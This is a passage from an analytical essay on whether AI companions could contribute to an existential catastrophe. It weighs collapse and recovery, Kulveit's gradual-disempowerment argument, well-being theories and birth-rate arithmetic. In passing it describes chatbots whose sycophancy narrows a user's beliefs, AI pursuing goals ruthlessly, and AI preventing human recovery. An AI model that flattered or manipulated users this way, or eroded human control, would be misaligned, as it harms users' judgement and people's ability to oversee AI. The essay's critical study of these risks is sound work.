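Past recoveries were slow and often incomplete. Riris and colleagues found that the median downturn lasted 98 years and that 86% ended with the population still below its starting level, often because another downturn interrupted the recovery. But their median recovery score implies that a typical recovery regained about 78% of the loss. The study covered regional declines in much simpler societies and left out regions with no reported downturns, so it is only a rough guide to a global collapse.

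Jehn estimates that rebuilding from nothing would take roughly 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Going from hunting and gathering to settled farming would take about 2,000 years, reaching a complex pre-industrial society 2,500 more, and industrialising another 500. The estimate assumes good conditions, such as a stable climate. It also assumes that survivors lose everything, including farming, which a blackout would be unlikely to cause. If humanity has a million years ahead of it, a 5,000-year setback would take up 0.5% of that time. Even if such a collapse killed billions of people, it would be a global catastrophe rather than an existential one.

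The collapse would be existential only if it prevented recovery or led to extinction. Rodriguez thinks extinction within a generation is unlikely even if 99.99% of people die. In one calculation, eight million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all 800 die out is about 1 in 3,000 (0.99⁸⁰⁰).

The calculation assumes that each group's fate is independent of the others', but if every group had lost the same skills to AI, they might all fail for the same reason. Arnscheidt and colleagues add that the smallest population able to survive often depends on how well its members cooperate, and may be much larger than genetics alone would require. However, Rodriguez estimates that between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, who could presumably manage without AI.

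Failure to industrialise again is a more serious possibility. Jehn expects survivors to get back to a pre-industrial level but is unsure about the last step, industrialisation, which arguably happened independently only once, in Britain. Bostrom's worry about used-up coal applies here, though metal would be easier to get because people could melt down scrap from the ruins. Arnscheidt and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the world could recover. Bostrom's scheme would class a permanent failure to recover as permanent stagnation, though Cremer and Kemp might not call it a catastrophe.

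Social erosion contributes little to these obstacles to recovery, which are mostly physical. It would probably also fade after a collapse. AI companions need electricity and data centres, so the attack that destroyed the grid would also stop them from replacing people's friends. Survivors would need their neighbours much more than people do now. The first years might go badly because people had forgotten how to cooperate, and that could determine how many survived. But their great-grandchildren would never have spoken to a chatbot, and it is hard to see why they would still be unable to cooperate.

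A collapse might also do permanent harm even if civilisation recovers. Haydn Belfield, who has written on collapse and recovery, commented on the summary by A Happier World that unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but can't be ruled out. Belfield thinks it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's. A society that had lost the habits of trust and self-government before the collapse might rebuild its factories under a dictator. This would be an existential catastrophe only if the dictatorship lasted, and why it would last needs a separate explanation.

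The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the argument, which Kasirzadeh also mentions, that accumulated AI harms might contribute to a global catastrophe. There is at least one reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, though she writes that there is "no inherent reason" to think so. In the paperclip story, a superintelligent AI stays in control and prevents people from recovering. After an accumulative collapse, nothing would be deliberately preventing recovery, so anyone who expects the survivors not to recover has to explain what would stop them.

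### How later work has used the hypothesis

Several later works borrow the idea without filling this gap. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey, divides AI's systemic risks into decisive and accumulative ones, and includes damage to knowledge, mass unemployment and human enfeeblement among the accumulative risks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites Kasirzadeh as related work, but its own argument concerns a loss of human influence that could happen without a collapse. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) applies the hypothesis to jobs and education, and describes falling shared prosperity and impaired learning as "likely to have cascading dynamics leading to catastrophic transitions", although Kasirzadeh's scenario can't support the claim that this is likely.

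Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) make a more modest argument, closer to the subject of companionship, in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. They define accumulative risk by the repetition, order and persistence of a person's exchanges with AI, and don't claim that such harms are as severe as existential threats. In their main example, a user keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, though, the chatbot learns which explanations the user accepts and keeps offering them, until the user finds it harder to consider other explanations.

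If that happened to millions of people, sycophancy could lead to the low trust that makes disasters worse. Li and colleagues present this as an illustration, not as evidence that chatbots usually have this effect. They explain that such evidence is hard to get because a slow loss of confidence in other people, unlike a dangerous answer, doesn't leave a record that anyone can inspect. And if a user becomes more isolated, the chatbot may have caused it, the isolation may have led the user to the chatbot, or both.

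## The argument that people lose influence over their culture

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a route to existential catastrophe that, unlike Kasirzadeh's, does not require a collapse. This is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people in them. It could happen while the power stays on and elections take place on schedule. *Gradual Disempowerment* set out the argument in January 2025, and a conference paper, *Position*, did so again later that year.

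The careers organisation 80,000 Hours breaks the argument into six claims in a profile also called *Gradual Disempowerment*. Large systems such as economies and governments roughly serve human interests today. They do so because people vote, choose what to buy, and supply the labour and thinking that keep these systems running. As AI takes over that labour and thinking, the systems will serve people less well. AI may also win important roles partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly than people do, which would make the problem worse. When one system starts to serve people less well, it can cause others to do the same, as when rich companies gain influence over a government. People could therefore lose their influence gradually, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

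People could lose influence over their culture without any AI system plotting against them. Companies and politicians who adopt AI early do well, so their rivals copy them. Later, a company's board might overrule its AI advisers and the share price might fall because the advisers had the better strategy.

The economic part of the argument is largely about jobs, while AI companions belong to the part about culture, meaning the beliefs, habits and tastes that people pick up from one another. *Memetic Capture* (2026), a follow-up, treats culture as the start of the whole spiral, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state.

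### Ideas that need living carriers

Kulveit's 2026 essay *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* describes culture as a form of evolution. Ideas evolve if they vary, if some versions spread better than others, and if copies resemble the originals. Recipes for Black Forest cake meet all three conditions. One version might spread because it tastes better, and another because it looks good on Instagram. But no recipe is millions of words long or deadly to make, because recipes have always spread through people, who had to be able to remember them and survive making them.

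The essay's title refers to a disaster in southern Africa. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman, Nongqawuse, prophesied that the dead would return with healthier animals and expel the British if her people first killed all their cattle and got rid of their grain. Disease was already killing the herds, which made the prophecy easier to believe. The Xhosa slaughtered about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. Hardly anyone believes the prophecy today, and Kulveit thinks this is because it ruined the community that might have passed it on.

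Germs face a similar limit, because one that kills its hosts too quickly has little chance to spread. The limit disappears if the germ lives mainly in another species and only occasionally infects people, since human deaths then don't slow its spread. Kulveit thinks that harming people would likewise not slow the spread of ideas that pass mostly between AI systems.

Suppose, for example, that a belief does so much damage that every 100 believers recruit only 70 replacements. The number of believers falls each round, from 100 to 70 to 49, until the belief dies out. If AI systems also persuade 50 new people each round, however badly earlier believers fared, the number instead settles at about 167 (50 ÷ 0.3), even though the belief is just as harmful.

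There has been at least one small case of an idea passing through AI in this way. In May 2024 Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off, which it had taken from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried it and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing the article to recommend an eighth of a cup. (Few people can have eaten the result.)

Kulveit thinks a belief that persuades people to put their resources into spreading it is a more likely danger than a repeat of the Xhosa disaster, which he doesn't expect. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* discusses one possible example, the view that AI should replace humanity. Thinking about the risks of AI is painful, and believing that replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable takes that pain away, so the view could spread widely whether or not it is true.

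### How companionship could change a culture

Affection and patience have always been scarce because giving them takes time and energy. AI companions make something very like them easy to get and almost unlimited. Kulveit and colleagues add that societies have few defences against this. People have had centuries to develop proverbs about flatterers and rules about gambling, but they have inherited no warnings about machines that are kind at any hour.

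Pressure to take part could then grow. If most of a teenager's classmates plan their weekends through AI companions, a teenager who refuses to use one may miss invitations. Someone looking for a partner may find that other people have come to expect the patience of a machine. Culture would also change faster, because a company can test a new AI personality on millions of users in a week, while customs for living with it might take a generation to form.

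The supply is already abundant. The lack of defences may be temporary, since California and China both moved to regulate AI companions within a few years of the products becoming popular. The pressure to take part is the least convincing step, because nobody needs an AI friend to keep a job. That pressure is easier to see at work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with the chatbot Claude, suggests that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work fits human values less well.

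### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, but their lives may stay the same or even improve. A novelist whose books sell as well as ever, among a hundred times as many books by AI, has lost influence only in this sense. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer protect their own basic interests. The prevailing ideas might work against them, for example, and they would have no means of changing those ideas. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that position to "cattle in an industrial farm", a phrase quoted by Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*

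They concede that a world with many AI companions is not obviously bad in itself. It would be a case of relative disempowerment, and many people might enjoy it. But they worry that people who supply little of their own culture will later have less say over how it develops.

In an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud, a co-author, described how a comfortable loss of influence might become dangerous. People might live in luxury apartments for a long time while a machine economy grows around them, until land or energy becomes scarce. By then, the prevailing view might be that it is decadent to use an acre and its sunlight for a few human families when the same resources could run millions of more appealing digital minds. Duvenaud admitted that he had no conclusive story in which people fail to keep even a small share, and called this one of the fuzzier parts of the argument.

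### Was culture ever on people's side?

The 80,000 Hours profile acknowledges wars and pollution, but points out that humanity has grown more numerous, richer and longer-lived. But much of that improvement is recent. In the published highlights of Rob Wiblin's interview with him, Duvenaud explains that Western states have treated people well because they needed educated workers and soldiers, which covers only the last two or three centuries.

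Cultural evolution removes practices that quickly destroy their carriers, but it can leave slower harms in place, so it doesn't guarantee that culture serves people. A reader of Kulveit's essay gave the example of toxic immortality elixirs, which stayed in use in China for centuries. Tobacco is another example, because the smokers it kills usually die long after they have had the chance to pass on the habit. Kulveit also accepts that the worst lasting ideologies tend to survive by directing their harm at outsiders.

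Removing the limit that stopped the Xhosa prophecy makes little difference to ordinary loneliness, because a population that was lonely but healthy and employed would never have reached that limit. Childlessness could be an exception, since a community without children has to recruit from outside to survive. Otherwise, the argument applies mainly to cultures far more destructive than any that today's AI companions seem likely to produce.

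Another reader pointed out that more than nine million Xhosa are alive today. The prophecy failed, the survivors gave it up, and their descendants recovered. Recovery would be harder if the same harmful idea took hold everywhere at once. But a third reader argued that AI may make that less likely by letting people generate their own entertainment, which would split up mass culture.

### Whether AI still has to please people

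Developers train chatbots on human approval and sell them to human customers, so companions that nobody likes will disappear. Tom Davidson objects more broadly in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that even if AI supplies nearly all culture, people will decide what is in demand as long as they still own most of the wealth. He also argues that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others, including the children of those exploited, will copy people who are flourishing.

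Kulveit replied that culture shapes what customers want. He gave the example of anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, which can influence Elon Musk's opinions even though Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people behind them. Davidson answered that people would still own the AI systems that produce the culture. He also thought that a habit that seriously impaired Musk, such as constant phone use, would reduce his influence and so wouldn't spread. Another participant doubted that ownership would help much, because people who own media companies already compete to produce clickbait.

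Today's AI companions spread through people who choose to use them, so culture still depends on human hosts. But users' approval is a poor guide to their welfare. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that voters on Chatbot Arena preferred validation even when a user was wrong about a relationship. The check that Davidson expects from status also works only if others can see the harm, and a man who has let his friendships lapse but still turns up to work may look fine.

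Abundant AI-made content could also help people defend themselves. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who was hostile to it, partly because nobody on its own side was as witty. A participant in the discussion of Davidson's post argued that AI would end that shortage of engaging work on one's own side. Even if only 1% of AI-made content favoured human interests, that 1% might be just as engaging as the rest, and people could choose it. That seems right for essays and films, but it is less reassuring about AI companions, because the most pleasant companion may be a harmful one.

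Davidson also wrote the strongest version he could of the argument he was criticising. In it, people come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, and companies stop offering AI that is candid about awkward subjects because its candour makes them look bad. A minority still seeks the truth, but everyone else hears its warnings as attacks. Davidson found this coherent and more convincing than expected, though he thought changes that large were unlikely.

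### Noticing the change and turning back

Davidson's most practical objection is that a slow problem gives people time to study it as it develops and to use AI to help solve it, which may be impossible in a sudden takeover. Kulveit answers that losing influence "will probably feel fine", because people will also acquire a culture that explains why the loss is good. Having a vote doesn't help if what people want is itself the problem. Kulveit gives the example of the Xhosa, who he says would have voted to kill the cattle.

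A little evidence suggests that people can miss this kind of influence. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) cites research by Glickman and Sharot in which small errors of judgement grew over repeated exchanges with AI, and participants didn't realise how much the AI had contributed. But that was an effect on individuals, and in a whole society, journalists, opponents and worried parents can also notice trouble.

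Social media offers a partial test, because its algorithms have been selecting ideas for years, whether or not the people who hold them thrive. One reader of Kulveit's essay argued that anyone who accepts the argument about AI should either consider social media an existential threat too or explain the difference. The reader guessed that mild versions of the harm are likely and gave the existential versions a probability of perhaps 10%, assuming that people have capable AI advisers that do what they are asked. *Memetic Capture* is more pessimistic, claiming that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions. But the only work it cites for this dates from 2014, which is weak support for such a large claim.

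Jedlička thinks the scenario treats people as onlookers. He argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group model feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out feedback that would slow it down. People who feel managed by a machine may well rebel because of what psychologists call "reactance", the urge to win back a freedom that seems under threat. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and other campaigners have gone on hunger strike. The European Union, China and the United States also regulate AI very differently, so a worldwide, permanent loss of influence looks less likely.

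Resistance can fail. Jedlička concedes that the Luddites, who smashed textile machines in 1811 and 1812, had little lasting direct effect, and warns that past escapes don't guarantee the next one. People who grow attached to AI companions could also come to defend AI. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists" facing anti-AI radicals. A reader of Kulveit's essay mentioned a somewhat similar case, in which users fought to stop OpenAI retiring GPT-4o. If a large part of the population loves its AI companions, a government that wants to restrict them will face strong opposition.

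AI advisers might warn people in time. Duvenaud thinks this would work if everyone received a wise AI on the same day and asked it what was best for humanity, but he expects the most powerful people to get the best systems first and to use them mostly for their own ends.

Davidson still doubts that the leaders of a few states and companies would let themselves lose control if they had truthful AI to warn them. He finds the scenario convincing only when it ends with AI that doesn't do what people want or with a small elite in charge. He thinks it is about ten times less likely than either of those outcomes that everyone loses power while AI works as intended. Kulveit replied that people can keep formal power after losing real power, as British kings did. Another participant objected that kings gave up power after rebellions and beheadings, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss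 of power.

Some of this could become measurable. At the time of Duvenaud's interview, Deger Turan, another co-author, was helping to plan a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud was also working on language models trained only on text from before about 1930, to see how well they predict later headlines and whether similar methods could forecast social change. Wiblin called the whole set of ideas a "beta version", and Duvenaud agreed that historians and social scientists should develop them better.

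### Losing influence while living well

Even a complete handover of decisions might not be a catastrophe. Davidson points out that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand over to well-meaning, more capable AI could be a grave mistake. According to the 80,000 Hours profile, some versions of disempowerment could look like a utopia. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls the loss existential only if people have lost both meaningful influence over civilisation and any realistic means of regaining it. A country full of AI companions doesn't meet that condition while its citizens can still ban them, redesign them or switch them off.

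Duvenaud replies that people should keep control so that they can choose a good future, instead of hoping that competition happens to produce one. He puts the probability of "doom" by 2100, by which he means a world where almost everything he values has been destroyed, at 70% to 80%. The figure covers more than gradual disempowerment, because he expects a faster takeover or a failure of alignment to interrupt the slow process. It also depends on his values, and he says it would drop to 5% or 10% if he counted a future of thriving, competing digital beings as a good one.

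Some people would object that keeping human values in charge forever is itself a form of lock-in, a state of the world that nobody can leave. If people a thousand years ago had fixed their values permanently, most of us would now call it a disaster. Duvenaud calls the appearance of moral progress since then an optical illusion, because any generation that judges the past by its own standards will see change towards those standards as progress. Wiblin counters that if moral truths exist independently of us, fixing our values early would be as bad as freezing science in the year 1000.

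Duvenaud accepts that a good future probably leaves most decisions to AI, as long as people would approve of the results if asked. But if Kulveit is right about culture, AI would by then have helped shape their answer.

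## The argument that the resulting way of life would be the catastrophe

Kasirzadeh's argument ends in collapse and Kulveit's in a loss of power. A third argument needs neither. People might stay safe and rich and keep control of their governments, and yet live in a way that throws away most of what the future could have been worth. The argument has four premises:

1. Most people come to prefer AI to other people for most social needs.
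2. Their lives lack something of great value, such as mutual relationships or self-direction.
3. People formed by this way of life no longer want to leave it.
4. A permanent loss of that kind is an existential catastrophe.

In Bostrom's scheme the outcome would be a flawed realisation, reached without a shock or a tyrant.

### Preferring AI to people

Some people already prefer AI partners. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of posts in a Reddit community about AI companions, quotes a user who compares choosing an AI partner to choosing filet mignon over a petrol-station hot dog. Another user still sees friends but no longer feels attracted to real people, because love "isn't worth the risk of being hurt". But even in this community, avoiding human relationships was a theme in only 4.3% of posts. The second user had also replaced only romantic relationships, whereas the premise is about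 most social needs.

Chamie (2026), in *Chatbots & AI Companions*, puts the number of active users of dedicated companion apps at between 50 and 100 million, or about 1% of humanity. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use to less contact with people, but Freire and colleagues warn that observational findings can't show which causes which.

The preference could spread because AI companions require so little of people. *The Code That Binds Us*, by Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, quotes a Replika user who was glad not to have to deal with a partner's family, children or friends. Someone used to that might find human company tiring and retreat from it further. This is plausible for some people, but extending it to most of humanity means predicting how tastes will change, and nobody has a good record of doing that.

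### What theories of well-being say

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean whatever is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to useful for getting something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of it into three families, which differ on how good a contented life among AI companions would be for the person living it.

| Theory | What makes a life go well | A contented life among AI companions |
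|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | The greatest balance of pleasure over pain | Good, if it is as pleasant as the alternatives |
| Desire (preference) theories | Getting what you want | Good or bad, depending on what people want |
| Objective-list theories | Having certain goods, such as friendship or knowledge, whether or not you want them | Lacking, if AI can't supply real friendship |

Jeremy Bentham's simple hedonism values a pleasure only by its duration and intensity. The encyclopedia's test case is a soul in heaven who must choose between eighty years as a human being and a life as an oyster with very faint pleasures. If Bentham is right, the oyster's life is better if it is long enough, a conclusion many people reject. John Stuart Mill replied that some pleasures are better in quality, and that people who have experienced both kinds should judge which are better. A follower of Mill could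 therefore rank the pleasure of human friendship above that of chatting to a machine, but only if people who know both agree.

On a desire theory, wellbeing consists in getting what you want, and Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) stresses that this is different from feeling satisfied. If a man wants somebody to care about him and his chatbot feels nothing, his desire is unfulfilled however loved he feels. But if all he wants is a pleasant talk before bed, the chatbot gives him what he wants. If people across a society gradually stop wanting anyone to care about them, a simple desire theory has the odd implication that they lose nothing by going without it.

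The claim that contented people are missing something of great value requires either an objective list theory of well-being or a desire theory based on more than what people want now.

### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism is Nozick's (1974) thought experiment *The Experience Machine*, which imagines a device that stimulates the brain of someone floating in a tank so that they seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Customers choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and once inside they believe it is all happening. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life. If so, something must matter to us besides how life feels. He suggested that we want to do things as well as feel that we are doing them, and that we want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone who has spent years in the tank is neither brave nor kind.

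In 1989 Nozick added an example closer to companionship. Few parents would wish their child a happy life that depended on undiscovered lies, with friends who secretly sneered and an apparently faithful spouse who had affairs. The child would want the love to be real, and would enjoy it only because it seemed real.

Unlike people in Nozick's experience machine, most users of AI companions know that they are talking to software, and they still go to work and bring up children, which weakens the comparison. Nozick also thought the machine's pleasures "quite acceptable in limited doses", and he excluded cases where the alternative was dire. His example therefore counts, if at all, against a society whose members turn to chatbots when they could have had each other's company, and not against a widower who talks to one because he has nobody else.

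Some people say they would plug in. *A fake friend AI companions are exactly that* (2025), an opinion article, mentions students who told its author they would consider it. Nozick asked such readers to check whether their first impulse had been to refuse, before a theory about pleasure talked them out of it. But the impulse may itself be unreliable. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story and asked people to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along. Many chose to stay. Perhaps people cling to whatever life they already have, which would make the refusal weaker evidence that reality matters. (It would also make it more likely that people brought up with AI companions would keep them.)

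### Whether a machine can be a friend

The philosopher John Danaher defends friendship with robots in a 2017 essay for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology. He starts from Aristotle's distinction between friends who are useful, friends who are fun, and friends who share values and make each other better people. This last type, which Danaher calls Aristotelian friendship, is supposed to need mutual concern, honesty, equality and a variety of shared situations. Critics say a robot can't meet these conditions because it has no inner life. Danaher replies that we can't observe our human friends' inner lives either. We judge them only by their "performance", meaning how they behave, so a robot that behaved equally well would meet the same standard. He defended this view at greater length in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019).

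A friend's behaviour is our evidence that they care, but we want them to actually care. In Nozick's example, the spouse and friends behave perfectly in front of the victim, and hardly anyone thinks that is enough. Danaher could answer that they behave badly elsewhere, by sneering behind the victim's back. That answer is fair, but it doesn't justify counting an AI companion as a friend whose warmth comes from a company's wish to keep a subscriber.

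Lott and Hasselberger (2025) argue in *With Friends Like These* that you can't be a friend to a chatbot, whatever it does for you. Friends care about each other's good for its own sake, and today's AI systems, in their view, have no good of their own. A dog can live well or badly whether or not it is useful to its owner, but a companion app has no such interests. A user can feel affection for an app but, if Lott and Hasselberger are right, can't sensibly wish it well.

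Their argument covers only existing AI systems. Some philosophers think AI could have well-being. If a future AI companion did, people could care about its good as they care about a friend's, and a world full of such friendships might have gained something. The claim that life with AI companions lacks mutual relationships therefore depends partly on what goes on inside AI systems, which nobody has settled.

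Danaher also has a better, more modest defence. Most human friendships fall short of Aristotle's ideal and are still worth having, so a robot that is only useful or fun may be worth having too. It might also improve friendships between people. For example, if a robot helps a frail father wash and dress, his daughter can visit him as a friend instead of a nurse.

This defence assumes that the daughter still visits. Danaher accepts that if robots can't be friends in Aristotle's sense, it would be bad for an old person to have no other company, but he thinks the fear of this happening is overstated. So his essay is mainly an objection to the prediction that AI will replace people. If AI did replace them, and if machines can't care, he would seem to agree that something important had been lost. The size of the loss would depend on whom the machines replaced, since replacing a lifelong friend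 would be a greater loss than replacing a tennis partner.

### Losing judgement as well as company

Nir Eisikovits, who studies AI ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston, argues that people could also lose self-direction. In *AI Is an Existential Threat*, published in Scientific American in 2023, he calls the danger existential "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense", meaning that AI could wear away abilities and experiences that people consider essential to being human. His main example is judgement. He expects people to get worse at everyday decisions, such as whom to hire, who should get a loan and what to watch, as algorithms take them over. He also expects recommendation systems to leave less room for lucky accidents, and chatbots to end the writing assignments that teach students to think.

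Eisikovits dismissed apocalyptic risk partly because the AI of 2023 carried out narrow tasks and couldn't attack infrastructure by itself. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that this reason is out of date. His worry about judgement doesn't depend on that reason, and it has become more pressing as AI has taken on more work.

He expects humanity to survive with an impoverished way of life. He doesn't say the loss would be permanent or would take away most of what makes life worth living, so his essay supports only part of the four-premise argument. His use of "existential" can also mislead. A harm can affect what it means to be human, as the invention of writing presumably did, without coming close to an existential catastrophe.

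Manzini and colleagues connect the loss of company with the loss of self-direction. A friend who disagrees with you gives you a reason to think again. Someone whose assistant agrees with everything loses that chance, and may come to expect agreement from people too. But Manzini and colleagues add that nobody is obliged to use an assistant for self-improvement, just as nobody has to choose friends who improve them.

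### Contented people who don't want to leave

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain what he called adaptive preferences, which people form when they unconsciously adjust their wants to what is available. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and the treatment of women. Someone who has never had enough food, schooling or respect may stop hoping for them and report being content. Sen and Nussbaum concluded that contentment can be poor evidence that a life is going well.

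AI companions fit this pattern only once enough people have withdrawn from social life. Someone who downloads an app at first gains an option, whereas the fox lacks one. But later, a woman who would like to spend Saturday with her neighbours finds that none of them go out any more, and after a few years she decides that she never much enjoyed spending time with neighbours.

If her contentment is of this kind, it probably won't last for ever. Elster thought that adaptive preferences, unlike preferences based on learning, tend to reverse when the missing option becomes available again. They are therefore a good reason to distrust what contented people report, but a weak reason to think those people are stuck.

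The change would be permanent only if something kept renewing the preference. Manzini and colleagues describe one possible mechanism, in which recommendation systems have an incentive to shift what users want towards things that are easier to supply. A company that sells companionship could profit in the same way, and it would have the same incentive with each new generation of customers. Even then, the effect would have to survive changes of government, rival products and teenagers' rejection of their parents' habits.

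### When outsiders may call a contented society ruined

A hedonist would never call such a society ruined while it stayed as happy as it could be. Someone who agrees with Nozick might call it ruined even if nobody in it complained, because Nozick held that contact with reality matters "whether or not we desire it". Several philosophers fall between these positions and would ask what people would want in better conditions. Serene Khader, who has written a book on adaptive preferences, looks for preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, formed in bad conditions, and that the person would probably give up in better ones. Manzini and colleagues describe "ideal preferences", meaning what people would prefer if they were fully informed and had time to think clearly.

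Mill suggested asking people who know both sides, which could be done as an experiment. Volunteers who rely on AI companions could spend two years in a town with plenty of sociable people, then choose which way of life to keep. If most of them went back to their companions, the case for calling their old lives ruined would look weak. The trial would have to be long, because people who had never had a close friend would be bad at friendship at first and would find it unpleasant.

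The outsiders can also misjudge this way of life, since most of them have never depended on an AI companion. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* contrasts optimists, who think ties with machines might have a new kind of value, with pessimists such as Sætra, who thinks love for a robot would be based on power, convenience and control instead of mutual respect. A critic who grew up before chatbots could easily mistake a relationship of the first kind for one of the second. Colonial officials made a far worse mistake of this sort when they took Indigenous children from their families, often believing they were rescuing them from an inferior life.

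Outsiders have a stronger case against a way of life when people's contentment depends on a false belief, such as that a chatbot misses its user at night, or when people try to leave and can't. Outsiders can check for both without deciding what the best life is. It would be much harder to condemn a society whose members understood their AI companions, could give them up and chose to keep them.

### "The death of our humanity"

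Stein (2024), in *The Personhood Conferral Problem*, describes a loss that could be permanent whatever people prefer. He imagines an AI system that serves as a child's nanny and tutor until the child prefers its company to any person's. Children, he argues, learn to speak and to act morally among people who hold one another responsible for what they say. A shopkeeper who hangs up a "closed" sign and keeps selling owes her customers an explanation, but a calculator that shows a wrong answer owes nobody anything, and Stein thinks the same is true of a chatbot. A generation raised mostly by machines might therefore never acquire the abilities that make people human, and might not see itself as the same species as its ancestors.

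Stein calls this "the death of our humanity, as distinct from the death of humanity". Human bodies would go on living, but without the traits we associate with being human. He credits the phrase to a 2024 book by David J. Temple. *Introduction from the New Book on "First Principles & First Values"* uses it mainly for AI systems of social control, which might "trap us in subhuman forms of life". Temple is a pseudonym, and Stein is one of the two main writers behind it, so the two works amount to one source.

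This is the best available reason to expect the damage to be permanent, because adults who had never learned to hold one another responsible couldn't teach their children to. But Stein infers that children who grow up with machines won't learn responsibility from the claim that nobody can hold machines responsible. That is an inference about developmental psychology, and he cites no study that tests it. Children with an AI tutor usually also have parents, siblings and classmates. To be permanent, the damage would have to reach nearly every child in the world, since any community that kept its children away from such machines could later teach the others. Stein himself proposes an age limit of 18. "Subhuman" is also a dangerous word for people who would have had no say in how they were raised.

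### How much would be lost

Even a permanent loss counts as a catastrophe only if it is big enough. Suppose a third of the value of a good life comes from pleasure, a third from relationships with people, and a third from everything else, such as knowledge and achievement. If AI companions permanently took away the relationships and left the rest alone, the future would lose a third of its value. That falls short of 50%, the lower of the two thresholds Greaves considers reasonable. If people also stopped directing their own lives, so that their knowledge and achievements no longer counted for much, the loss would be two-thirds, which passes the lower threshold but not her preferred 90%.

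These shares are invented, and values may not simply add up. If pleasure is worth very little in a life without real ties, losing the ties would also take away most of the pleasure's value, and the total loss could pass 90%. The last premise is easy to accept if "a loss of that kind" means a loss of nearly everything, but the second premise then becomes much harder to defend, because AI friendship would have to be so much worse than human friendship that a peaceful, healthy and happy world keeps only a small part of its possible value.

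### Too few children

The demographic version of the argument avoids most of this dispute about what makes a life good. If people who preferred AI partners had too few children, humanity could shrink towards extinction, and almost everyone who cares about the future, including hedonists, would count that as a loss.

A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself without migration. The figure is above two because slightly more boys than girls are born, and some girls die before they can have children. With 1.4 births per woman, each generation is two-thirds the size of the one before. Ten generations later, after 250 to 300 years, a generation is under 2% of the size of the first (0.667¹⁰ ≈ 0.017). If the whole world shrank in that proportion, about 140 million people would be left. Falling to 10,000 people would take about 34 generations, or nearly a thousand years.

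This arithmetic shows the effect of a constant birth rate and is not a forecast. Birth rates have never stayed constant for close to 250 years, and the United Nations estimates that the world average is still slightly above 2.1. Birth rates also differ between groups. Suppose that 99% of people have 1.4 children per woman, while the other 1% belong to communities that avoid AI partners and grow by half each generation. If children keep their parents' habits, the small group outnumbers the large one after six generations. The total population falls to about a fifth of its starting size and then grows again. Some children would leave these communities, which would slow the recovery, but humanity would die out only if every such group disappeared or changed its ways.

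Low birth rates are also much older than AI companions. Fertility in Japan and much of Western Europe fell below replacement level in the 1970s, about forty years before Replika existed. Birth rates are low partly because people marry later, housing and childcare cost more, and contraception lets couples have the number of children they want. Anyone who blames AI for a low birth rate today has to separate AI's effect from these other causes.

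There seems to be no direct evidence so far that AI companions lower birth rates. They might, since the Reddit user who had lost interest in real people is presumably less likely to start a family. About four billion people are now of childbearing age. Even if all 100 million users of companion apps were among them, and every one stayed childless because of the app, births worldwide would fall by about 2.5%. A fall of that size would lower a country's birth rate from 1.4 births per woman to about 1.37. The real effect must be far smaller, because many users would have had no children anyway and others will still have them.

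## What studies show about AI companionship and human contact

Researchers have started to measure whether AI displaces human contact. The most informative studies are randomised experiments, which randomly assign people to use AI or not. The groups should then start out about equally lonely, so any later difference is probably due to the AI. Surveys reach more people and follow them for longer, but their participants choose whether to talk to a chatbot.

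### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or only one. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

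About 84% of these people said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether ordinary use of AI, rather than use for company, replaces contact with other people, as in the school class whose students take their homework and quarrels to a chatbot.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group, a small effect. The fourteen-day group also had more contact with people in person (0.18) and felt better supported by others (0.10). The gap in time spent socialising grew over the fortnight, while working hours stayed about the same. Two weeks after the experiment ended, when everyone was free to use AI again, the gap in loneliness was 0.16.

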